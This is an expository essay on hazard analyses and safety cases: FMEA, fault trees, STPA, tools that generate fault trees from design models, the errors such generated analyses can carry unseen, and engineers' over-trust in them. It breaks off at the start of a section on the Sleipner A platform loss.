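# Automatically generated safety analyses and the risk that engineers trust them too much

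## Hazard analyses, safety cases and what it means to generate them

A hazard analysis is a systematic study of the failures and interactions through which a system could cause harm. Engineers in aviation, car making, nuclear power, defence and other hazardous industries write them while designing a system, and regulators or customers expect to see them before the system goes into use. People wrote these analyses by hand for most of the field's history. Software can now draft them, either by applying fixed rules to a design model or by using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes new text on request. AI developers also use AI to help write safety evaluations of their own systems.

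A tool can generate a complete-looking hazard analysis in minutes, and an engineer can read and sign it without anyone knowing what it left out. How much this matters depends on what the documents are for and how many omissions there already were in those engineers wrote themselves.

### The methods and their vocabulary

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a *hazard* as a system state that will lead to a loss if the conditions around the system are at their worst. For example, a nuclear plant is in a hazardous state when it is releasing radioactive material. The plant's designers control the release, but not the wind or where people live, which determine whether the release injures anyone.

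A *failure mode* is a way in which a part can stop doing its job, such as a bearing cracking. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) collects failure modes in a table. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (Shefa and Topcu, 2025) describes a procedure in which the analyst lists what each part should do, how it could fail, what would cause the failure and what would follow, first locally and then for the whole system. The analyst also scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores. For example, a cracked bearing with scores of 8, 3 and 5 gets 120 and ranks above a worn seal with 60. Because the scores are the analyst's own judgement, their product looks more exact than it is.

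An FMEA works up from the parts, whereas a *fault tree* works down from an unwanted event, through AND and OR gates, to the failures that cause it. According to Kabir's *An overview of Fault Tree Analysis and its application*, H. A. Watson invented the method at Bell Laboratories in 1961 for the Minuteman missile. Kabir gives the example of a fire detection system with a smoke detector and a heat detector. The system fails only if both detectors fail, so an AND gate joins the two failures.

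A *minimal cut set* is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the unwanted event, but would not be if any one of them were removed. The fire detection system's only minimal cut set is the failure of both detectors. If the heat detector can fail through either a dead sensor or a broken wire, there are two minimal cut sets: smoke detector failure plus dead sensor, and smoke detector failure plus broken wire. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's guide to the method, gives special attention to cut sets with a single member, because one failure is then enough to cause the event.

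FMEA and fault trees mostly look for things that break. *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), the subject of Leveson and Thomas's handbook, also covers accidents in which every part does what its designers specified. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback, and then looks for *unsafe control actions*, meaning commands (or missing commands) that lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four kinds, which the handbook illustrates with an aircraft's automatic brake:

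- The command does not come: the brake stays off during the landing roll.
- The command comes when it should not: the brake engages during a normal take-off.
- The timing is wrong: the brake engages too long after touchdown.
- The duration is wrong: braking stops before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

The Mars Polar Lander was lost even though no part had failed. Its software was supposed to shut off the descent engines when sensors on the landing legs registered touchdown, but unfolding the legs also produced false signals. Engineers could expect these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, and the software shut off the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, describes the unsafe control action as the computer disabling the thrusters while the spacecraft is in the air.

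A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The UK Ministry of Defence guidance *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS Online, 2024) takes this definition from the ministry's safety standard. For the automatic brake, one claim might be that it never engages during take-off. The argument might be that the software blocks the command until the wheels carry weight, and the evidence would be test records. Hazard analyses determine which claims the safety case has to make, so a hazard missing from the analysis is usually missing from the safety case too.

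### Who writes, reviews and approves them

Industries divide this work differently. In British defence procurement, the contractor that supplies the system usually writes the analyses and the safety case. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the contractor must identify "all hazards and associated potential accidents, from all credible causes" within the agreed scope, keep the analysis consistent with the changing design, and keep enough information for others to review and repeat the work.

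The ministry, not the contractor, may appoint an Independent Safety Auditor to examine all this. Froome (2005), in *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments*, traces the role to a 1991 interim standard, which introduced it because most defence projects then lacked an objective outside opinion on safety. A project safety committee reviews the safety case report, a summary of the case at a given milestone, before an official with delegated responsibility authorises it.

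ASEMS Online defines what each signature on such a report means. People who *agree* the report confirm that it fairly represents the current situation, within the scope of their own knowledge. Those who *endorse* it assert that it meets policy and good practice. Whoever *authorises* it accepts responsibility, and the authorisation signifies that the project followed due process and addressed all identified risks. The ministry therefore signs only for the hazards on the list, even though the contractor is obliged to identify all of them.

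The guidance partly allows for this by telling projects to keep trying to refute the evidence and arguments throughout the system's life. If counter-evidence appears, the validity of the whole case is open to question again, and the ministry may have to take the system out of service.

### Why nobody can confirm completeness in advance

A hazard analysis contains only what its analysts thought of and considered worth including. Stamatelatos and colleagues write that the faults in a fault tree "are not exhaustive", because the tree includes only those the analyst judges realistic. Leveson and Thomas add that software has made systems so complex that engineers now find it much harder to foresee all system behaviour before operational use.

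In one of their examples, a rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's movement triggered the devices, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. A careful analysis of the device alone, or of the ferry alone, could easily have missed this problem.

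Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found, and many more. The claim needs some caution because they advocate the method and refer readers to workshop presentations for details. Even if the claim is true, the STPA analyses may still have missed scenarios, as the older analyses did.

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) provides a rare measurement of how much competent people miss. It used a defence project in which two contractors competed for the same contract, with the same user requirements and safety standard. An assessor judged both teams' principal safety engineers competent, and the teams spent 344 and 350 hours on the preliminary hazard list, the safety criteria and the initial safety case. Independent auditors matched up the two hazard lists halfway through the phase and again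 at the end.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 67.5 |
| End of phase | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46.9 |

(The halfway figures leave out some optional features that the project later abandoned.)

The last column comes from a method that biologists use to count animals. They tag one catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch carries tags. The estimated total number of hazards is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the number that both found, so at the end of the phase it was 40 × 41 / 35 ≈ 47. On that estimate, each team had found between 85 and 88 per cent of the hazards. Real differences between the two designs explained some of the mismatch, but not why only one team listed excessive vibration and only the other listed inadequate ventilation. The ministry later told the winning contractor about some of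 its potential omissions, which it could do only because a second team had done the same job.

The estimate is probably optimistic. It assumes that the two searches were independent and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Both teams used similar techniques and checklists, so both would have missed a hazard that such techniques tend to miss, and the estimate would leave it out. The estimate also comes from a single case study, and matching the hazards took judgement. Waiting does not settle the matter either because, as Caseley and colleagues observe, accidents may not have revealed every hazard even by the time a system leaves service.

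Ladkin (2016) disputed the view that completeness is impossible. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a post to a system safety mailing list, he found it odd that people hold this view when analysis teams spend much of their time discussing whether they have achieved completeness. He proposed writing down an objective criterion, showing that the analysis contains every hazard the criterion covers, and then asking what the criterion leaves out (quoted in Bennett's reply under the same title). Drew Rae objected that this requires a complete causal model of the system that is kept accurate. Ladkin answered that engineers had said much the same about formal methods in software, and that several firms now routinely deliver critical software demonstrably free of run-time errors.

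Ladkin is right that relative completeness is worth having. In STPA, for example, Leveson and Thomas call their four kinds of unsafe control action provably complete, so a team can check that it has considered all four for every command. But the team takes the commands from a diagram it drew and the contexts from what it could imagine. Although software is well suited to filling in every cell of a table, it is much less clear that it can identify a missing column.

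### Three degrees of automation

The simplest tools handle formatting and cross-references. They number the hazards, link each one to the requirements that address it and flag broken links. An engineer still supplies every hazard, and the worst such a tool can do is lose or misfile one.

*Model-based safety analysis* goes further by deriving fault trees or FMEA tables from a formal model of the system using fixed rules. Kabir explains that analysts build most fault trees by hand, often from informal models that fall out of date as the design evolves, which makes the analysis inconsistent or incomplete. With tools such as HiP-HOPS and AltaRica, engineers record in the model how each component can fail, and the software computes how those failures combine. The same model yields the same tree every time, and an engineer can trace each branch back to an entry in the model. Shefa and Topcu found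 four ways of connecting FMEA to system models, ranging from automatic conversion of one model into another to engineers reading standard diagrams by hand, but no established standard.

A language model can write a hazard analysis without a formal model of the system. An engineer gives it requirements, a design description or a few paragraphs of plain text and asks for an FMEA or a list of unsafe control actions. No fixed rule derives the entries from the text, so a second run can produce different ones. A reader also cannot tell from an entry alone whether it is based on the documents or on the model's training data.

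A *generated analysis* is a hazard analysis, safety case or safety evaluation whose first full draft comes from software, whether the software applies fixed rules or uses a language model. Using software only to format an analysis does not make it a generated analysis. The *source description* is the design model or set of documents that the software works from.

### Over-trust and the opposite error

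*Over-trust* means relying on a tool more than its accuracy warrants, so signing off after a quick read may be sensible with one tool and reckless with another. If a tool finds 90 of every 100 hazards, an engineer who starts from its list and then searches seriously for the rest is relying on it about as much as its accuracy warrants. An engineer who treats the list as finished over-trusts the tool, even if the list happens to be complete. Automation bias, the habit of letting an aid's output replace one's own search, is one cause of over-trust.

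Nobody can establish the figure of 90 for a real system, because that would require comparing the tool's list with a full set of hazards, and no such set exists. In practice, evaluators would probably compare the list with an analysis by experts, and the two defence contractors show how much such analyses can differ. A tool that matched one team's list perfectly would also miss every hazard that team had missed.

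Rejecting correct output is also a mistake. If the tool lists inadequate ventilation and the reviewer dismisses the entry as machine-made padding, the hazard stays in the design. If the reviewer distrusts the tool so much that the team redoes everything by hand, the team loses the time it hoped to save, and the analysis may lag behind the design again. Late discovery is expensive. Shefa and Topcu cite figures that put the cost of correcting a fault during production or testing at about ten times the cost during development. A fair assessment compares a generated analysis with the one engineers would otherwise have written, which would have its own gaps and delays.

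### Two pumps and one supply

A small system shows how these methods work and where they can go wrong. Two pumps circulate cooling water through a plant that must not overheat. Either pump is enough by itself, but both run on the same electrical supply. The unwanted event is the loss of cooling flow.

For an FMEA, the analyst goes through this system part by part. For a fault tree, the analyst begins with the loss of flow and works down to its causes. For STPA, the analyst begins with the commands that start and stop the pumps. A tool that generates any of these analyses works only from the source description, and the person who wrote that description may or may not have included the electrical supply.

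## How fixed rules turn a design model into a fault tree

A wiring diagram of the two-pump system shows that both pumps depend on one supply, but not what happens to the cooling flow when a pump stops. A tool needs both facts to derive a fault tree. Engineers can provide the missing information in two ways. In *failure-logic composition*, they annotate each component with the ways it can fail and pass failures on, and the tool joins the annotations together. In *model checking*, they write a model of how the whole system behaves, add faults to it, and have a program search it for every route to the unsafe state. Sharvia and Papadopoulos, in *Integrating Model Checking with HiP-HOPS in Model-Based Safety Analysis*, describe these as the two prominent approaches in the field.

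### Composing a tree from annotated components

HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies) is a well-known tool for failure-logic composition. Papadopoulos, Grante and colleagues (2005) explain in *Continuous Assessment of Designs and Re-use in Model-Based Safety Analysis* that the engineer starts with a diagram of the components and of the material, energy or data that flows between them. The engineer then considers whether each component's output could be missing, present when it should not be, too high or low, or too early or late. For each plausible deviation, the engineer writes a logical expression for its causes, which may be faults inside the component or deviations that reach it from elsewhere.

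One of their examples is a computer-operated valve. No flow leaves the valve if debris blocks it, if it sticks shut, if no flow arrives, or if the control signal is too low. The expression covers only the valve and its own connections, so the engineer can write it without thinking about the rest of the plant.

The two-pump system needs four such expressions if the only deviation of interest is a missing output:

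| Component | Annotation |
|---|---|
| Supply | No power = supply fault |
| Pump 1 | No flow from pump 1 = pump 1 fault OR no power |
| Pump 2 | No flow from pump 2 = pump 2 fault OR no power |
| Pipe junction | No cooling flow = no flow from pump 1 AND no flow from pump 2 |

The tool begins with the unwanted event, "no cooling flow", and works backwards. At the junction it finds an AND, so it draws an AND gate with one branch for each pump. At each pump it finds an OR between a fault in the pump and a loss of power. It follows the loss of power back along both connections and arrives at the same supply each time, so it records one shared event. With P1, P2 and S standing for the three faults, the tree is:

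(P1 OR S) AND (P2 OR S)

Multiplying this out gives four combinations: P1 with P2, P1 with S, S with P2, and S alone. S is enough by itself, so the two pairs that contain it are not minimal, and the tool drops them. That leaves {supply} and {pump 1, pump 2} as the minimal cut sets.

Suppose that each pump fails once in 1,000 demands and the supply once in 10,000, and that the three faults are independent. Cooling fails if the supply fails, or if the supply works and both pumps fail:

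0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000101

This is about 1.01 in 10,000, and the supply accounts for 99 per cent of it, so a third pump on the same supply would make almost no difference. An analyst who overlooked the shared event and treated the two branches as independent would give each a failure probability of about 0.0011 and multiply them. The result, roughly 1.2 in a million, would be more than eighty times too low.

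In *Automatic Generation of Static Fault Trees from AADL Models*, Joshi, Vestal and Binns present a prototype that works similarly on AADL (Architecture Analysis and Design Language), a standard notation for describing a system's hardware and software. Their annotations are small state diagrams in which a component starts free of error and enters a state such as "loss of availability" when a fault occurs inside it or an error arrives from outside. The tool builds a graph in which each component points to every component that could send it an error. It then works backwards from the error state the engineer has marked as a hazard, and writes the fault tree in the format of CAFTA, a commercial program already widely used at Honeywell.

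An AADL model also records which processor runs each program, so the tool can trace a software failure to a faulty processor even when no data connection links the two.

Loops are harder to handle because a backward trace through them would never end. In the prototype's example, two programs take input from each other. The tool stops tracing when it reaches a component it has already visited on the same branch. Joshi and colleagues call this approach "rather simplistic" and say it needs rigorous evaluation.

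### Searching a model of the system's behaviour

FSAP/NuSMV-SA, a tool from the Italian research institute ITC-IRST, uses model checking. As Bozzano and Villafiorita explain in *The FSAP/NuSMV-SA Safety Analysis Platform*, the analysis starts with a model of the working system, written as a set of states and the possible steps between them. The engineer chooses failure modes, such as an output that is stuck at one value or inverted, from a library, and the tool inserts the corresponding code into the model. The engineer also defines the condition that counts as the unwanted event.

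The program takes the system's initial states, adds every state that it can reach from them in one step, and repeats this until no new states appear. From the result it keeps the states in which the unwanted event holds. It then discards every variable except those that record failures, and reduces what is left to the smallest combinations:

cut sets = minimise(∃n. Reach ∧ TLE)

Here Reach is the set of reachable states, TLE (top level event) is the set of states in which the unwanted event holds, and "∃n" means discarding the variables n that do not describe failures.

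In the two-pump system, three components can each be working or failed, which makes eight combinations. The flow stops in the four where the supply has failed and in the one where the supply works but both pumps have failed. Reducing these five combinations gives the same two minimal cut sets as before.

Bozzano and Villafiorita's example adds two bits and keeps only the last binary digit. If both inputs are zero, the output should be zero. The output is wrong if it sticks at one or if exactly one input flips. If both inputs flip, the errors cancel out, because one plus one gives zero in the last digit. The tool can report this because its cut sets can include the condition that a particular part has *not* failed.

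A behavioural model can also account for the order of events. de Bossoreille, Delavault and colleagues (2023), in *MBSA Modelling guide and validation report*, give the example of a power supply with a monitor. If the supply fails first, the monitor detects it, but if the monitor fails first, the later loss of the supply can stay hidden. An ordinary fault tree joins the two failures with an AND gate, so it treats both orders alike.

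Generating a fault tree this way can take a lot of computing, since the number of states can grow explosively as a model becomes more detailed. Bozzano and Villafiorita tested their tool with the aircraft maker Alenia on six models of a system that drives an aircraft's hydraulic and electrical equipment. The tool generated a fault tree for the simplest model in under a hundredth of a second, and for three more detailed models of one side of the system in at most 205 seconds. Two models covered both sides in more realistic detail. The tool ran out of memory on one, at 1 gigabyte, and ran out of time on the other, at 72 hours. Computers and algorithms have improved since then, so the exact limits are out of date, but more detailed models are still harder to analyse.

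The trees can also be hard to read. Sharvia and Papadopoulos point out that model checkers generally produce flat trees, which list all the cut sets under one OR gate. Bozzano and Villafiorita found more than 200 cut sets for a single safety requirement on a model of the Airbus A320's hydraulics. HiP-HOPS trees follow the structure of the design, so a reader can see how a failure spreads from one component to the next.

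### What the tool guarantees

If the program is correct and completes its search, it finds every minimal combination of the modelled failures that leads to the unwanted event *in the model*. No engineer working by hand can guarantee this for a system with hundreds of parts. The model and its annotations are the kind of written criterion that Ladkin proposed.

The guarantee does not cover failures that the engineers left out, so if nobody had drawn the electrical supply, {supply} would be missing from the result. Engineers also cannot always include a failure they know about. Joshi and colleagues warn that the AADL error notation cannot express certain types of failure mode, which analysts must consider separately. The version of FSAP/NuSMV-SA that Bozzano and Villafiorita describe treated every failure as permanent, so it could not represent a pump that cuts out briefly and restarts.

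The probability of 1.01 in 10,000 also depends on the accuracy of the failure rates that someone entered, and on the assumption that nothing besides the supply can disable both pumps at once.

### What engineers still have to do

People still define the unwanted events, draw the system, choose the failure modes and write the annotations, so Papadopoulos and colleagues call HiP-HOPS "semi-automatic". Volvo tried it on a prototype steer-by-wire system, in which electronics replace the mechanical link to the wheels. The models had hundreds of components, and the analysis produced tens of thousands of cut sets. The initial annotation was "far from trivial", although reusing annotations saved substantial effort later.

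Engineers can reuse annotations more for some components than for others. A simple valve does the same job everywhere, so its annotations can go into a library, but engineers generally have to annotate a programmable controller afresh because it does something different in each system. However, the valve's annotations assume that the fluid always flows in the same direction, so an engineer who installs the valve where the flow can reverse must extend them.

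Design changes create more work of this kind. Suppose engineers add a self-check that shuts a component down whenever it would send an output at the wrong moment. The component now fails by sending no output instead of a dangerous false one. The tool can regenerate the whole tree at once, but first a person has to notice the new kind of failure and rewrite the annotation.

Bozzano and Villafiorita also found that mechanical and hydraulic parts do not fit easily into diagrams with inputs on one side and outputs on the other. A leak can lower the pressure throughout a pipe, and an engine failure can affect parts earlier in the chain. The modellers had to add these backward effects deliberately.

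Designers then have to decide what to do about the results. If losing a function is almost harmless but a wrong output is catastrophic, Papadopoulos and colleagues recommend designing the function to "fail silent", meaning that it stops rather than sending bad data. If every failure of the function is catastrophic, they recommend a design that tolerates faults. The analysis gives designers a basis for this choice, but they still have to find a workable solution and analyse the design again, because a fix can introduce new errors.

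### How well researchers have tested the benefits

Supporters say these methods save time, keep the analysis consistent with the design and let engineers compare alternatives early. In *Automatic Generation of RAMS Analyses from Model-based Functional Descriptions*, Kaukewitsch, Papist and colleagues (2020) illustrate the last point with a fire alarm that has three detectors. If the controller raises the alarm when any detector reports a fire, the generated tree shows that all three detectors must miss the fire for the alarm to fail. If the controller follows the majority, two are enough, but the system is better at avoiding false alarms because one faulty detector can't cause one. To compare the two designs, the engineer only has to swap the controller and generate the trees again. This example shows that the method can work on a simple system, and the researchers limit it to simple logic.

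Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *DECISIVE*, measured the time saved. They asked two safety professionals to bring two system designs up to a target safety level, which involved an FMEA and the choice of safety mechanisms. Each person did both systems once by hand and once with the researchers' tool:

| System | By hand (minutes) | With the tool (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor power supply, 102 elements | 505 and 497 | 62 and 57 |
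| Underwater vehicle control unit, 230 elements | 1,143 and 1,166 | 105 and 110 |

The tool made the work about eight to eleven times as fast. Practice on the same system probably does not explain the difference, because the participant who used the tool first was no quicker by hand afterwards. But the researchers gave the person using the tool ready-made reliability data and a list of safety mechanisms, and the reported times exclude the time spent preparing these. Two participants are also too few to estimate how much time a typical team would save.

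In the same study, one participant wrote FMEAs by hand and the other produced them with the tool. Their results differed by 1.5 per cent for the smaller system and 2.67 per cent for the larger, and both participants identified the same safety-related components. This shows that the two analyses agreed. Wei and colleagues treat it as evidence of correctness, but they had no independent list of the right answers. The task was also narrower than building a full fault tree. For models in the tool's own notation, the algorithm flags components that lie on every path from input to output and can lose their function. On the two-pump system it would flag the supply, but not the combined failure of both pumps.

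*Automated Fault Tree Generation from Requirement Structures* (Andersson, 2015), a master's thesis carried out at the truck maker Scania, compared fault trees more directly. It used a program to generate trees for a fuel gauge and a steering system with a backup hydraulic circuit. The program worked from data on how failures spread and from Scania's safety requirements, which state what each part guarantees and what it assumes about other parts.

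Andersson first built trees for both systems by hand from the same requirements. They matched the generated trees at every level, which he attributes to both using the same information. The match is good evidence that the program applied the rules correctly, but it could not reveal anything missing from the requirements.

He then made another tree for the fuel gauge with a Scania employee who knew the system. The two trees were similar, but the generated one broke the central control unit down into low-level software and hardware, while the expert's tree gave more detail on two neighbouring control units that the generated tree showed as single boxes.

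This is encouraging, but the fuel gauge was an easy test. It has no redundancy, so any single failure in the tree is enough to cause the hazard. The comparison therefore did not test whether the program and the expert would agree on combinations of failures. Scania did not normally use fault trees, so its employees had little practice in making them. The generated trees also left out error handling, failures that set off further failures, and common causes. Andersson suggests also using such comparisons to check the requirements, which may be inadequate where a generated tree differs from an existing one.

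Bozzano and Villafiorita checked their tool in a different way, by comparing its results for the A320 hydraulic system with those from an earlier analysis of a model by the French research centre ONERA. The results agreed. Since Bozzano and Villafiorita had translated ONERA's model automatically, the agreement is evidence that the search algorithm and the translation work, but not that the model describes the aircraft accurately.

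### Use in aviation

The A320 model was written in AltaRica, a language that several aerospace companies have adopted for safety analysis. An AltaRica model describes each component by its possible states, the events that change them (including failures), and the rules that link inputs to outputs. Tools can turn the model into Boolean equations, as for a fault tree, or search it for dangerous sequences of events. de Bossoreille and colleagues report that an aircraft system usually has from 5 to more than 50 unwanted events to analyse. With fault trees, an analyst must work out the full scenario for each one, whereas an AltaRica user adds a short condition to a single shared model.

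Their guide comes from a French project whose participants include Airbus, Dassault Aviation and Thales. It uses two commercial tools, Cecilia from Dassault and SimfiaNeo from Airbus Protect. Industrial interest goes back much further. In *Evaluation Altarica / OCAS autour d’une architecture avionique d’un Regional Jet* (2007), Thales Avionics engineers Morel and Chauvet set out to compare AltaRica results for a regional jet with an existing fault tree analysis. Boeing engineers later worked with Italian researchers on the wheel brake system analysed in *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015). These projects show sustained investment, but not routine use. In 2020, Kaukewitsch and colleagues at Siemens wrote that experts across industry still made fault trees mainly by hand.

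The 2023 revision of the main aviation guideline on safety assessment introduced model-based safety analysis, according to the software vendor Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*. Writing before its publication, de Bossoreille and colleagues quote a version that defines the method as modelling a system's content and behaviour, using a "Failure Propagation Model", to provide safety analysis results. They add that certification bodies had issued no requirements for it.

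The method is optional under SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), which describes a process that companies may use to address certification requirements and states that "other processes may be equally effective". A manufacturer that chooses to generate its fault trees with software must still establish, through tool qualification, how far it may rely on the output.

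## Errors that a generated analysis carries without showing them

Suppose that the person who draws the two-pump system leaves out the electrical supply. Each pump can then fail only through a fault of its own, so the tool finds a single minimal cut set, {pump 1, pump 2}, and multiplies two probabilities:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

The tool calculates a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that the plant will lose its cooling on any given demand. The true figure is 1.01 in 10,000, about a hundred times higher. The tool's calculation is correct for its model, but the model doesn't match the plant.

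The generated tree also looks tidier than the correct one. It has one AND gate above two faults, repeats no event, and shows no single failure that would stop the flow. A reviewer who hopes to confirm that the design survives any single failure will find apparent confirmation.

An engineer who draws the fault tree by hand can also forget the power supply, but has to ask what could stop a pump and may think of the supply then. A tool only follows the connections in the model, so it misses a supply that the model leaves out.

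### Where errors enter

The missing supply is an error in the source description. Errors can also enter through the annotations, the translation between tools, the names that link components, the numbers, or a later change to the design. The table gives an example of each from the two-pump system, with the same failure probabilities as before unless noted otherwise.

| Where the error enters | Example | Reported failures per million demands | True failures per million demands |
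|---|---|---|---|
| Source description | The model omits the supply | 1 | 101 |
| Annotation | The annotations cover a power cut but not low voltage, which stops both pumps once in 5,000 demands | 101 | 301 |
| Translation | A "2" at the junction means that two pipes meet there, but the safety tool reads it as "two pumps needed" | 2,099 | 101 |
| Names | Pump 2's annotation says "power loss" where the supply's says "no power" | 1.1 | 101 |
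| Numbers | Someone enters the supply's failure probability as 1E-5 instead of 1E-4 | 11 | 101 |
| Design change | Each pump had its own supply when the tool made the tree, but engineers have since merged the two | 1.2 | 101 |

Design models often leave out things a safety analysis needs, because they were made for another purpose. *Binding Fault Logic to System Design* (Clegg, Stamp and McDermid, 2021) describes how Rolls-Royce engineers added failure logic to the design model of a jet engine's control system. The model suits failures that pass from one function to the next, but it doesn't cover lightning strikes, fuel leaks, common causes or zonal analysis, which looks at how parts can affect others nearby. Engineers have to add these from other sources, and a fault tree generated from the design model alone would not show that they were missing.

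The low-voltage example, an annotation error, is harder to spot than a missing supply because the supply is in the tree with a correct fault beside it. A reviewer may well conclude that someone has dealt with the electrical side. HiP-HOPS reduces this risk by making the engineer consider whether each output could be too low, but the engineer can still wrongly decide that low voltage is harmless.

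A correct annotation can also go unused. In the notation that Joshi and colleagues used, the failures of a component that contains other components are either derived from the failures of those parts or described in a separate summary. The summary is the default, and with it the tool ignores the annotations on the parts. An engineer could annotate two pumps in detail, forget to change the setting for the pumping unit that contains them, and get a fault tree based only on the unit's summary. A reviewer would see one box where there should be two pumps, and could easily take it for a deliberate simplification.

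**Translation.** Anyone who knows the plant would catch the misread "2", because the tree would show one pump's failure stopping the flow. Other changes of meaning are less obvious. Joshi and colleagues' tool draws a special gate for failures that matter only in a certain order, but CAFTA, the program that receives the tree, treats it as an ordinary AND gate. The calculated probability then errs on the side of caution, because it also counts the harmless order, even though the diagram is correct.

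In the fire alarm that Kaukewitsch and colleagues modelled, the tree for a missed alarm lists only the detectors' failures to notice a fire. It omits the case where the controller sends no output at all, apparently because they defined the unwanted event as the controller sending the signal "no alarm". Whether silence during a fire is also a missed alarm depends on equipment outside the model, and a reader who looks only at the tree would have no reason to raise the question.

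Software checks do not reliably catch errors made in converting one model into another. *Integrating Safety Analysis into Model-Based Systems Engineering for Aircraft Systems* (Lai, Robert and colleagues, 2021) reviews a method that converts design models into AltaRica. The AltaRica tools include a checker, but it can miss errors introduced by the conversion, so safety engineers have to check the converted model by hand.

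When the tool looks for the source of pump 2's "power loss", it finds no component with an output of that name. If it treats the unmatched input as something that never fails, the analysis makes pump 2 immune to power cuts. The cut sets are then {pump 1, pump 2} and {supply, pump 2}. A reviewer will still find the supply in the tree, but the tree doesn't show that losing the supply is enough by itself to cause the top event. A tool that reports unmatched names would expose the mistake immediately.

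If a generated fault tree gives a supply's failure figure as 1E-5 instead of 1E-4, its shape and cut sets are still correct. Only someone who checks the number against its source, or who knows roughly how often such supplies fail, would notice the error.

The calculation can also be wrong when every input is right. *Can We Trust PSA?*, an article on the nuclear industry's probabilistic safety assessments, found that calculations from minimal cut sets give wrong results in a significant proportion of cases. A common shortcut is to add the probabilities of the cut sets. For the two pumps this gives 101 per million, which is accurate because all the failures are rare. But if an earthquake gives the supply a 50 per cent chance of failing and each pump, independently, a 60 per cent chance, the shortcut gives 50 + 36 = 86 per cent, while the true figure is 68 per cent.

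**Design change.** The tree with two supplies was correct when the tool produced it, but the engineers later merged the supplies and the tree stayed the same. A reviewer can discover the problem only by comparing the current design with the version used to generate the tree. Lai and colleagues describe this as a common difficulty in aircraft development.

All these errors can occur when a tool applies fixed rules perfectly, and language models can add others.

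### Why consistency checks miss absences

Some errors leave a contradiction in the record. If one table gives the supply's failure probability as 1E-4 and another gives 1E-5, software can flag the difference without determining which value is correct. It can also flag a reference to a component that no longer exists.

Clegg and colleagues describe scripts that check whether every failure mode feeds into a gate or a connection, and whether every functional failure leads to a top-level hazard. Such a script would find a supply fault that an engineer had drawn but forgotten to connect. It would miss the error in the tree with the mismatched name, because the supply fault still reaches the hazard through pump 1. It would also miss the error in the tree with no supply, because the failures that tree does include are all connected.

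A consistency check compares one statement with another, so it cannot find something that nobody has stated. If a model omits a pump's electrical supply, software can detect the omission by comparing the model with another record, such as a purchasing list that includes the supply or a rule that every pump must have a source of power. The other record must have a different origin, because a parts list exported from the faulty model would lack the supply too.

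Readers are not good at noticing omissions either. In the 1978 experiments in *Fault trees*, people were "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out of a tree. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) examined a related effect. When researchers remove branches from a tree, people should move all of those branches' probability to the one labelled "all other", but they move only part of it. Both studies concern probability estimates, so they do not show how many missing failures a safety engineer would find by searching, but they do suggest that a catch-all branch is weak protection against omissions.

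### When the design and the check share a model

Safety engineers traditionally built their own model of how a system fails. According to Clegg and colleagues, people sometimes claimed that this model made the system safer by providing an independent check. Opinion has since moved towards a single shared model because of the expected gains in quality and productivity.

When a design and its safety analysis share a model, a mistake in that model affects both. Suppose the designer of a two-pump system wrongly believes that each pump has its own power supply, and models it that way. An analyst who builds a separate model after walking round the plant with an electrician may show both pumps on one supply. The two models then differ, and someone has to find out why. If the analyst instead generates a fault tree from the designer's model, the tree will repeat the mistake, so its match with the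 design is no evidence that the design is right.

In a hypothetical case where designers overlook a shared supply one time in ten, and analysts working separately do the same, both will overlook it one time in a hundred if their mistakes are independent. With a shared model, the rate returns to one in ten unless a reviewer notices the omission. The real benefit of separate work is probably smaller, because the mistakes, like the two defence contractors' omissions, are unlikely to be fully independent.

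Lai and colleagues propose a tool that would copy safety engineers' corrections from a generated FMEA back into the design model. This would save work and record each change, but it would also copy any wrong correction into the model.

Supporters of shared models reply, with good reason, that separate models diverge over time and that a model of last year's design is a poor check on this year's. Joshi and colleagues add that different safety engineers often produce substantially different trees for the same system, whereas generated trees use the same name for the same fault throughout. In the Rolls-Royce approach, a change to a component's specification shows up in the failure logic attached to it, so the safety team knows what to inspect again. Design engineers can also read the failure logic for their own components and serve as extra reviewers of the analysis.

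Clegg and colleagues regard rework after design changes as the largest single cost in safety analysis. They are convinced that a shared model will reduce it, but say they have no hard evidence for this. Projects take years and differ from one another, so fair comparisons are hard to make.

A shared model is the better choice early in a project, when the design changes every week and a separate analysis will often be out of date before anyone reads it. Once the design has settled, most of the inconsistencies should be gone, and the main danger is a wrong assumption that everyone has been using since the start. An independent analysis is then more useful, especially for hazards that could kill many people.

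A project could combine both approaches by generating all the trees from the shared model and asking someone who has not seen them to work out the causes of the two or three worst events from the wiring diagrams and the plant itself. For the two-pump system, this would take an afternoon at most. Lai and colleagues likewise treat generated analyses of aircraft systems as preliminary, since aviation standards still call for independent safety certification.

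### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord near Stavanger. Its designers had trusted an incorrect computer analysis of the forces in the concrete. This was a structural analysis, not a hazard analysis, but it is relevant here because engineers have documented in detail how the error got past the checkers.

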